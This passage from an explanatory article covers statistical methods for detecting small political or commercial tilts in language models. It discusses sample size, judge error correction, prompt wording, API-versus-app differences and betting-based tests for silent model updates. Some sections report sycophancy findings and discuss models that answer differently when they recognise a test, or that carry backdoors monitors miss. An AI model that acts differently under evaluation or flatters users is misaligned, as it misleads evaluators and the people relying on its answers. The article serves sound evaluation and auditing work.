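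All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to tilts. Sampling noise is probably high when two versions of a model answer close calls, where single answers vary most. But an update that changes only the answers about one company would shift the answers to some prompts a lot and others not at all, which would increase the prompt noise in the gap between versions. Wang's analysis also treats questions as unrelated, although many tests contain groups of similar ones.

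### How much similar prompts count

An evaluator who needs 2,000 prompts will often write 20 on each of 100 topics. If the model leans towards A on one prompt about rent control, it will probably lean the same way on the others, so the answers aren't independent.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview 20 households in each of 100 villages. Leslie Kish, an American survey statistician, introduced the term "design effect" in 1965 for the factor by which such a design increases the variance. For groups of *m* prompts it is

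$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar answers on the same topic are. It is 0 if two such answers are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they are always the same. The formula follows from the variance of a sum, as in Kish (1975), *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*. If *m* answers are independent, the variance of their sum is *m* times that of one answer. Correlation adds ρ times the variance of one answer for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the multiplier becomes *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing this by *m* gives the design effect.

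A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook in the data, but with 20 prompts per topic it gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 2,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 690 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect against 50% rises from 3.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that topics have equal numbers of prompts. If they don't, the correct average weights each topic by its number of prompts, so large topics count for more. Kalton and colleagues give an example with groups of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households and a correlation of 0.05. The plain average size is 20, which gives a design effect of 1.95. Weighting each group by its size raises the average to 26 and the design effect to 2.25.

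If a set has both unequal weights and similar prompts, Kish's formula multiplies the two factors. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, showed that the product is conservative, so if anything it overstates the loss. With the 1.36 from the earlier weighting example and the 2.9 from the topics, 2,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 510 independent, equally weighted prompts, and the minimum detectable effect would be 6.2 points.

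In household surveys, the correlation within groups is close to zero for many characteristics, such as age and sex, and often around 0.03 to 0.05 for others. Evaluators of language models have no such typical values to use, but the effect of grouping can be large. In 2024, Miller recommended that they use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates this effect from the data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, so the variance was about nine times what the ordinary formula gave. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

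#### Grouping in paired comparisons

In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is the one among the differences between the two models within a topic. A topic that shifts both models towards A by the same amount makes each model's own answers more alike but doesn't affect these differences. The differences within a topic are correlated when one model differs from the other mainly on certain topics.

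Kotawala checked whether MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, was large enough to detect the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten. Treating the questions as independent, Kotawala found that the test was too small to detect four of the nine gaps with 80% power. After correcting for the similarity of questions within a subject, Kotawala found that it was too small for six.

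For most pairs of models, the score differences on questions within a subject were barely correlated, with a median correlation of 0.001. But each subject has about 859 questions, so even that correlation nearly doubles the variance. The most extreme pair had a correlation of 0.036, which multiplied the variance by 31.5 (the design effect). These two models differed by 6.6 points, mainly because of particular subjects. Accounting for the correlation raised the number of questions needed to detect that gap from 432 to 13,621, which is more than the test contains.

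Fourteen subjects are few for estimating a correlation, so Kotawala repeated the analysis on resampled sets of subjects. The count was five or six in 99.9% of these sets. The count varied more with how Kotawala defined the groups. Splitting each subject in half gave five, grouping the questions by difficulty gave all nine, and random groups gave the original four.

Evaluators should apply this correction when they want to generalise beyond the 14 subjects in the test, because it treats those subjects as a sample of the many that the test could have included. If the claim is only about these 14, differences between subjects are part of the result and not a source of error. An evaluator who suspects covert steering on a few subjects should therefore report the tilt for each subject along with the overall average.

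### Estimating both kinds of noise

To plan an evaluation, the evaluator needs rough estimates of *V*<sub>prompt</sub> and *V*<sub>sampling</sub>, which can come from a pilot with at least two answers per prompt. Taking the variance of the prompts' observed shares overstates the prompt noise. For example, if the true share is 50% on every prompt, there is no prompt noise. But with five answers per prompt, the observed shares will still have a variance of 0.05, because five answers can't divide evenly and often split four to one.

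The remedy is to estimate the sampling variance from how much answers to the same prompt disagree, and subtract 1/*K* of it. Wang tested this with five answers to each MATH500 question. Without the correction, estimates of the paired prompt variance were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

A mixed model estimates the average and both kinds of noise together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of an answer in favour of A on prompt *i* are

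$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0,\tau^2)$$

Here μ is the level for a typical prompt, *u*ᵢ is how far prompt *i* departs from it, and τ measures how much prompts differ. The model is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed average with random departures. Averaging the fitted *p*ᵢ over the prompts in the test gives an estimate for the fixed set, and averaging over the whole normal distribution gives one for the population, including prompts that nobody has asked yet. Adding a random term for each topic can account for groups of similar prompts.

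Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy over the population, the estimates were close to plain averages, and the confidence intervals were narrower. The added precision depends on assumptions that the evaluator has to check, such as the normal distribution of *u*ᵢ. A simpler calculation is enough for accuracy on the fixed set, where the usual standard error is too large because it includes prompt noise.

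The models can also show where repeated answers would be useful. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that accuracy varied more from question to question on the table task, while answers to the same question varied more on the argument task. Repeated answers would therefore reduce the error more on the argument task, even though the average scores are about the same.

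When there are very few answers per topic, evaluators can use a hierarchical Bayesian model. It has a similar structure, but the evaluator also states in advance which values are plausible. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends such models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single task costs hundreds of dollars to run. The model pulls each topic's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest where there is least data. This prevents a few odd answers from looking like a strong tilt on one topic, but it can also hide a real tilt on only one topic. Nor can it make a tiny sample precise, since 20 independent answers have a standard error of 11 points.

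### Dividing 10,000 answers

Suppose an evaluator can collect 10,000 answers and wants to compare one model with an even split. Two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of one third, as in Miller's example, and two answers to different prompts on the same topic have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of a single answer, 0.25, then consists of 0.025 from differences between topics, 0.058 from differences between prompts on a topic and 0.167 from sampling noise. The variance of the estimate is 0.025 divided by the number of topics, plus 0.058 divided by the total number of prompts, plus 0.167 divided by the total number of answers.

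| Topics | Prompts per topic | Answers per prompt | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 20 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2,500 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 points |

The number of topics matters most. The earlier design, with 100 topics, 20 prompts on each and one answer per prompt, could detect a tilt of 5.3 points with 2,000 answers. Collecting five answers per prompt would take 8,000 more answers and lower the minimum detectable tilt by only half a point. With 100 topics, even unlimited answers would not bring it below 4.4 points. Detecting a two-point tilt takes at least 490 topics, however many prompts and answers the evaluator collects on each.

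If the claim is only about the 2,000 prompts in the first row, the same 10,000 answers can detect a tilt of 1.1 points. The difference between 1.1 and 4.8 points is a good reason to state which of the two claims an evaluation supports.

The table does not include the cost of new prompts. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as *c* answers, the best number of answers per prompt for a set of unrelated prompts is √(*c* × *V*<sub>sampling</sub>/*V*<sub>prompt</sub>). With the values from Miller's example, the best number is four when a prompt costs as much as eight answers.

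An evaluator can also adjust the plan according to how much repeated answers disagree. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use this disagreement to bound the error of an estimate. They tested their method on the programming test LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. Its confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of the 16, with a median reduction of 31%. The method helps most when repeated answers agree, so it will probably help less on questions where the model's answers are split.

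An evaluator comparing two versions of a model can use fewer prompts and collect more answers to each. Suppose each version gives 5,000 answers in total to the same set of prompts, sampling noise is as before, and the shift between versions varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 5,000 unrelated prompts and one answer each, the minimum detectable effect is 2.3 points. With 1,000 prompts and five answers each, it is 2.5 points, so writing 4,000 fewer prompts barely reduces precision. With 100 prompts and 50 answers each, it rises to 3.6 points.

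If the shift depends only on the topic, this calculation should use the number of topics instead of the number of prompts. An evaluation with 5,000 prompts on 100 topics then cannot detect a smaller shift than one with 100 prompts and 50 answers to each.

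## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

Collecting 4,900 answers to detect a two-point tilt reduces only random error. Systematic error pushes the estimate in one direction and stays the same size however many answers are collected. It can come from the choice of prompts, the judge that scores the answers, the format of the questions or the version of the product under test.

Suppose a model is even-handed, but a flaw in the test adds one percentage point to the share of answers favouring A. With 1,000 answers, the evaluator would wrongly report a tilt about 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 4,900 answers the rate rises to 29%, and with 50,000 it exceeds 99%.

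Evaluators rarely know the size of such an error, but they can sometimes put a limit on it. If the error could be up to one point in either direction, only a measured tilt of more than one point is evidence of a real tilt. The error could also cancel up to one point of a real tilt, so even with unlimited answers, evaluators can be sure of detecting only tilts larger than two points.

### Large samples that give precise wrong answers

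Survey statisticians have studied this problem in detail. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is always the product of three factors:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people whose answers the survey records, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without it, ρ can have a small nonzero value that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

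Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. Suppose a survey with that correlation reached 1% of eligible American voters, or 2.3 million people. The second factor is then √99, or about 9.9, and σ is about 0.5, so the survey would understate Trump's share by about 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula would give a standard error of only 0.03 points. A random sample of 400 people is typically off by as much as this survey.

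*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports an even larger error in a real survey. About 250,000 Facebook users a week answered questions about COVID-19 vaccination. Compared with official figures, by May 2021 the survey overstated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

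In a reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021) argues that Meng's measure isn't enough to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. This is fair, because a constant error cancels when one week is compared with another. But the error in this survey grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Comparing a model with an earlier version also relies on the error cancelling, so the evaluator needs some reason to think that the error is the same for both versions.

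A set of prompts can be unrepresentative in the same way. Suppose a model favours A on half of users' questions and B on the other half. If the questions on which it favours A are 4% more likely to end up in the test, it will appear to favour A on 51% of questions. An evaluator can check for this by having several people write prompt sets independently and comparing the results. Anything that all the writers overlook will still bias the estimate, and only a random sample of real user questions would reveal it.

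### How a judge's mistakes shrink a tilt

An AI judge that makes mistakes usually makes a tilt look smaller than it is. Suppose every answer favours either A or B. The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that it labels an answer A when the answer favours A. Its specificity, *c*, is the probability that it labels an answer B when the answer favours B. If the true share favouring A is θ, the share that the judge labels A is

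$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c)$$

The first term counts the A answers that the judge gets right, and the second counts the B answers that it mistakes for A. Writing θ as ½ + *t*, where *t* is the tilt, and subtracting ½ gives

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} = t\,(s+c-1) + \frac{s-c}{2}$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both sides, the last term is zero and the measured tilt is the true tilt multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1. For a judge that is right 85% of the time on each side, this factor is 0.7, so a two-point tilt appears as 1.4 points. Detecting this tilt then takes 10,000 answers, about twice the 4,900 needed with a perfect judge.

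With more answers, an evaluator can therefore detect the tilt despite this kind of mistake, but the measured tilt will still be too small unless the evaluator corrects it.

### How a judge creates a tilt

The term (*s* − *c*)/2 is more dangerous, because it doesn't depend on the true tilt. A judge that is right on 90% of A answers and 80% of B answers has the same average accuracy as before, but it makes an even-handed model appear to tilt five points towards A. Accuracies of 86% and 84% still create a false tilt of one point.

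A judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time can still be more accurate on one side than the other, which can create a false tilt. To check for this, the evaluator has to measure the judge's accuracy on each side separately. With 100 human-labelled answers on each side, the estimate of the false tilt has a standard error of 2.5 points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 5,100 labels in total.

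A check that takes less work is to swap the names of the two products or parties in the answers and have the judge score them again. If the judge favours one name, the scores will change with the names. The swap won't reveal a judge that misreads the kind of argument one side tends to make, because that argument stays in the text.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the evaluator knows *s* and *c*, the first equation can be solved for the true share:

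$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. People label a subsample of answers, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate *s* and *c*. The uncertainty in these estimates carries over into the corrected share, so the number of human labels limits the precision even if the judge scores millions of answers.

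PPI++, a newer method, starts with the share of A answers among those that people labelled. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the share the judge marks as A among all answers and the share it marks as A among the human-labelled ones. The multiple depends on how good the judge is. With a poor judge it is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

The table shows how each judge affects the number of human labels needed to detect a two-point tilt. The last two columns assume the judge has scored an unlimited number of answers, split about evenly between A and B. Without a judge, an evaluator would need 4,900 human labels.

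| Judge's accuracy on each side | A two-point tilt appears as | Answers needed without correction | Human labels, Rogan–Gladen | Human labels, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.8 points | 6,050 | 1,150 | 930 |
| 90% | 1.6 points | 7,700 | 2,760 | 1,760 |
| 85% | 1.4 points | 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,500 |
| 80% | 1.2 points | 13,600 | 8,700 | 3,140 |
| 70% | 0.8 points | 30,600 | 25,700 | 4,120 |

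The third column applies only if the judge is equally accurate on both sides, which is hard to check without human labels. Compared with using no judge, at 85% accuracy the Rogan–Gladen correction needs slightly more human labels and PPI++ needs about half as many. In simulations with human labels for 1% to 10% of 2,000 answers, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that PPI++ performed better, especially when the judge was poor.

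The Rogan–Gladen formula has the advantage of staying accurate when the labelled answers contain a different mix of A and B from the answers under test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues show that the basic method behind PPI++ becomes biased when the mix differs.

Results on real data suggest that the savings are still modest. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and corrected the results using human votes on 10% of the pairs. This removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. They also measured the accuracy of seven judges on this task. For all seven, human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction, although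 the correction came close with the strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction did better than human labels alone.

#### When the judge errs differently on two models

Comparing two models removes the false tilt if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the mistakes differ. It uses exam questions with known answers, so each estimate can be compared with the truth.

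On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Two AI judges scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen, because they graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the same error rates for both models increased the error, giving gaps of 33.0 and 21.8 points in the wrong direction with confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points.

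The mathematics results are closer to the problem of a small tilt because the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. The uncorrected judges' scores showed significant gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points. PPI++ brought these estimates below one point, with intervals about 14 points wide.

Fiedler recommends reporting *s* + *c* − 1 separately for each model, and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is only weak reassurance, since in mathematics the intervals for the difference included zero and the shared correction still failed. Two versions of one model probably write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, so the judge's errors should cancel better, but they could cancel less well if an update changes the style of answers.

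#### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the labels carry over into the estimates of the judge's accuracy. To correct for this too, an evaluator must know the humans' error rates and assume that, for answers of a given kind, humans and judge err independently. That assumption is doubtful for subtle slant, because a polite tone could mislead both.

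People grading the same answers can disagree considerably. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had two research assistants grade chatbot replies for eight behaviours, such as flattery and pushback. Their scores for individual replies correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more with the AI judge than with the other assistant. Having several people label each answer averages out their individual errors but not a political lean they all share, so an evaluator of political slant should recruit labellers from both sides.

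### Wording, answer order and language

The way a question is asked can also create a tilt. Suppose a model has no preference between products A and B but picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. If A comes first in 55% of the prompts, the model will pick A 51% of the time. Putting each product first equally often removes this error.

On political questionnaires, the effect of answer order can be very large. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on economic and social scales from −10 to +10. The test's scoring formula is secret, so they submitted 372 sets of random answers to its website and worked out the formula from the scores. A model that ignores the questions and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores +4.36 on the social scale, well into the authoritarian half.

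One study gave a political test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations, varying the language, instructions, answer labels and order of options. A model that chooses only by position scores zero when its results are averaged over four arrangements of the options and labels. The larger models still leaned left and libertarian after this averaging, so order alone does not explain their lean.

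A score near zero may not mean that a model is even-handed. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, but its individual answers leaned left or right about equally often even when it was told to adopt a political persona. It was apparently not responding to the content at all. Before treating a score near zero as evidence of even-handedness, an evaluator should check that the model's answers change when it is told to take a different position.

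Wording is harder to balance than order, because there is no complete list of ways to ask a question. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 89 political statements. Each statement had 30 variants, which combined ten introductions with three versions of the statement. One version reversed the statement's political direction, so that a model that agreed with everything would not appear biased. Across 88,110 responses, the measured bias was often unstable, though models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left. For some models, including GPT-3.5, the Political Compass Test gave a more extreme result than statements from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey.

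The researchers used a classifier to label the political stance of each response, then dropped the third of responses on which it was least confident. The classifier was much more accurate on the remaining responses than on the full set. But if it was less confident about answers from one side, dropping them would also have shifted the measured bias, just as selective non-response shifts a poll.

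The number of templates limits how small a tilt an evaluation can detect. If a template's wording typically moves a model's share three points up or down, detecting a two-point tilt takes about 18 templates, even with unlimited questions. Comparing two versions of a model on the same templates takes fewer templates if the wording affects both versions alike.

In the study by Debevc and colleagues, changing the test language shifted models' Political Compass scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. They treat this mainly as a measurement effect, because the models kept roughly the same relative positions in all 14 languages. But for French users, the answers in French are what matter. An evaluator who wants results that apply to a product's users worldwide should weight languages by use, and one who tests only in English should limit the claim to English.

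When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, their scores varied much less between configurations but moved 0.33 points to the left on the economic scale. The runs with and without reasoning also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Either way, choosing the format with the least variation does not guarantee the right answer, and the evaluator should test the mode that people use.

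### Programming interface and consumer app

Most evaluators send prompts through a programming interface (API), which lets software submit thousands automatically. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory of earlier conversations. Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, relied mainly on APIs.

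One of their tests used 1,000 pairs of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Each pair described the same conflict from opposite sides. The researchers counted how often a model told both sides they were not at fault. The model had to give a one-word verdict, so this test needed no AI judge.

| Model | API | App | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
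| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% | +9.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% | +16.2 points |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% | −39.3 points |

Submitting every prompt to the apps three times gave nearly the same result each time, so chance does not explain the gaps between app and API results. The direction of the gaps differs between companies, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction to API results.

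GPT-4o judged the other three measures, such as whether the model accepts the user's framing of the situation, and these results are less certain. Two people labelled 100 of the same responses. Where they agreed on framing, they flagged 30% of responses as accepting the user's framing, while GPT-4o flagged 52%. These figures imply that GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 25 responses that both people flagged, or 76%. If that rate held everywhere, GPT-4o could hardly flag more than 76% of any set of responses, but it flagged 93% of ChatGPT's responses in the app. The sample is small, but GPT-4o's error rates probably vary between models or between API and app, so part of the reported 30-point difference in ChatGPT's framing could come from the judging.

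These differences are far larger than a small tilt. Klem and Peters planned their study to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, which takes 796 responses per condition, and chose 1,000 prompts for each test. The smallest significant difference they found was 4.5 points, and it was no longer significant in one of the three app runs. They could easily have missed a two-point difference between API and app.

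Kirgis and colleagues had earlier compared ChatGPT's app and API in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with an AI model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, but the difference was smaller. OpenAI says the API versions used in the study are intended for evaluating the models in the app. The study had only 14 conversations per condition, so it could detect large differences but not small ones. The API result for GPT-5 had also reversed within two months.

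These studies show that an app and an API can behave very differently under the same model name, but they measured sycophancy rather than favouring a product or party, so they do not show that the two differ in tilt. An evaluator can check for that by also running a random subset of the prompts through the app. Showing that the app and the API agree to within two percentage points would take about 10,700 independent answers from each if both sets split evenly, though pairing answers by prompt could reduce that number. Both studies used fresh or temporary conversations, and even an app test run that way would give little evidence about the answers people get when their chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

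### Models that recognise a test

A model may also answer differently because a prompt looks like a test. Forced choices and questionnaire items look more like published evaluations than like ordinary requests for help. This can happen without any intention to deceive, for example if a company trained the model to be balanced on well-known political questionnaires and the training doesn't carry over to a request for help with an essay.

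Suppose a model has a two-point tilt in ordinary use but gives balanced answers to the half of the test prompts that it recognises. The measured tilt is then one point, and detecting it takes 19,600 answers instead of 4,900. If the model recognises every prompt, no number of answers will reveal the tilt. Human labels can't correct this, because the test answers are themselves balanced.

In an experiment by Debevc and colleagues, most runs moved slightly towards the centre when the prompt included a notice that the questions came from a political test, although this did not happen for every model and persona. The researchers attribute the shift to the framing of the task and not to any change in the model's politics. The experiment does not establish how often models recognise a test without being told.

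An evaluator can check whether a model answers differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same choice in two forms, once as a test question and once inside a realistic request. Detecting a two-percentage-point difference between the forms takes about 9,800 independent answers to each. A difference would show that the test question is a poor guide to ordinary use, though the cause could be the format and not recognition. If there is no difference, the model may still have recognised both forms as tests. Evaluators who can get real user conversations can reduce that risk by replaying them.

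## Testing whether a model has changed since an earlier version

An evaluator comparing a model with an earlier version needs far fewer answers to find out whether anything has changed than to find out whether the model has begun to favour something. Detecting a two-point shift takes about 9,800 independent answers from each version, while one method of detecting changes in general needs only 15 very short answers per check.

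Evaluators need such checks because providers can alter a model without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that the provider has not both disclosed and tied to a named version and date. The provider may have retrained the model, revised the system prompt, adjusted a safety filter or started sending some questions to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering requests is the one the company evaluated. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

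The model behind a name can change. DeepSeek's release notes show that "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models over 19 months. An evaluator therefore has to collect the earlier version's answers while that version is still available, including answers on subjects where a tilt might appear later.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A test with a 5% risk of a false positive has that risk every time an evaluator runs it. If an unchanged model takes 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. With 52 weekly tests, it is 93%.

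Repeatedly checking a growing set of answers causes a similar problem, because the running average fluctuates randomly and each look is another chance to find it beyond the threshold. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten looks at a clinical trial's data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look brings the overall rate back to 5%. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives nearly the same threshold, 1.0%, for ten looks at a website experiment. These corrections require a fixed number of looks, but someone monitoring a model may want to continue indefinitely.

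Checking continuously for a change makes false alarms common. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested what it describes as standard industry practice, which is to rerun an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. This method raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

### Testing by betting

A test by betting allows unlimited checks. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets 4% of their current wealth that each answer will favour A. An answer for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.04, and an answer for B multiplies it by 0.96. This multiplier is the betting score. If the model is even-handed, the betting score averages 1, so the gambler makes no money on average. That remains true if the stake varies, as long as the gambler sets it before seeing the answer.

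The evaluator raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. If many gamblers each start a fair game with 1 and stop on reaching 20, their average wealth can't exceed 1, so at most one in 20 can ever reach 20. This result is called Ville's inequality. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that it limits the risk of a false alarm over an unlimited period, so the evaluator can check after every answer and stop at any time.

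If the model's true rate of choosing A is 52%, the gambler's wealth grows by about 0.08% per answer. To detect a tilt in either direction, the evaluator can run one bet on A and another on B, each with an alarm at 40. At this tilt, the test raises an alarm within about 3,650 answers half of the time and within about 6,550 answers 80% of the time. A fixed-sample test needs 4,900 answers for 80% power. The betting test often finishes earlier, but it needs a third more answers to reach 80% power.

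These figures assume the best possible stake, which depends on the size of the tilt. A stake of 8% is best for a four-point tilt, but wealth doesn't grow at that stake if the tilt is two points. In practice, the evaluator has to learn the stake from earlier answers, which takes more data.

### An auditing test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to compare two versions of a model. The auditor gives both versions the same prompt and scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then converts the scores into a bet. For one prompt, the betting score is

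$$S = \frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here *b* is the score of the earlier version's answer and *b*′ is the score of the current version's. The network's output, φ, stays between −½ and ½ so that wealth can't become negative. The tolerance, ε, is zero if the auditor wants to detect any change. If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) are equal on average, so *S* averages 1. The network trains only on earlier batches of prompts, so each bet is fixed before the new scores arrive. The network can learn to bet on any difference between the distributions, including a change in the extremes that leaves the average the same.

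In the main experiment, the researchers trained the safety behaviour out of three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved ten altered checkpoints of each. They used prompts from a collection designed to test for toxic text, and an automated rater scored the answers. With up to 2,000 samples and 48 repetitions per checkpoint, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time even in the checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer samples for checkpoints that differed more from the original.

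To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5%, but each estimate came from only 24 repetitions, so a single false alarm makes the rate 4.2%. The mathematical guarantee is therefore better evidence than the experiment. They also compared the betting test with a standard test that was repeated after every batch, again with only 24 runs per model. The standard test gave two false alarms for each of two models and none for the third, while the betting test gave one across all three.

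Richter and colleagues conclude that hundreds of prompts are enough to detect a change, but removing a model's safety training is a large change. If two versions instead answered close calls independently and differed by two percentage points, wealth would grow by only about 0.04% per prompt, even with perfect bets and no tolerance. It would take about 7,500 prompts on average to reach 20.

#### What the tolerance does

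An auditor who wants to ignore unimportant differences can set ε above zero. Dividing by *e*<sup>ε</sup> reduces the wealth slightly on every prompt, so the test raises an alarm only if the difference between the models is large enough to outweigh that reduction. In one experiment, the researchers set ε to 0.0038, their estimate of the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At tolerances this low, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as translation and mathematics. That training had made the model's answers more toxic. At higher tolerances, the test detected fewer of these versions, as intended.

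The tolerance works badly for small tilts in yes-or-no answers. A tolerance of 0.02 should correspond to a difference of about two percentage points, and it reduces wealth by 2% per prompt. But on close calls that two versions answer independently, the best bet on a five-point difference increases wealth by only 0.25% per prompt, and wealth starts to grow only when the difference reaches about 14 points. The proof that the test eventually detects any difference above the tolerance assumes that the network finds a profitable bet, but no such bet exists below about 14 points. To allow for a harmless two-point shift, an evaluator would do better to check whether a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely beyond that margin.

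#### Changes confined to one subject

The researchers say their test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The same limitation applies to a tilt on one subject, because if a model changes its answers on only one of ten topics, pooling all the answers makes the shift ten times smaller.

The evaluator can instead keep a separate wealth for each topic and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 200, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. This takes about 1.8 times as many answers on the affected topic as monitoring that topic alone, while pooling takes ten times as many. In Li's experiment with a mild drop in quality on one topic, a pooled monitor never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, but a monitor that tracked topics separately detected it at all three. Neither approach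 can detect a change on a topic that the prompts don't cover.

### Detecting any change from the first token

Some APIs return each answer with log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens (fragments of text). Reading these avoids sampling noise, so an evaluator can detect a shift from 50% to 52% without collecting thousands of answers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use token probabilities to monitor models cheaply for changes. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers batch them with other users' requests. An exact comparison would find a difference almost every time, even if the model had not changed.

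They allow for the fluctuation with a permutation test. In their benchmark, they collect ten replies from each of the two versions and average the log-probability of each token within each group. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two groups' values, averaged over the tokens. They then repeatedly shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the one between the two versions.

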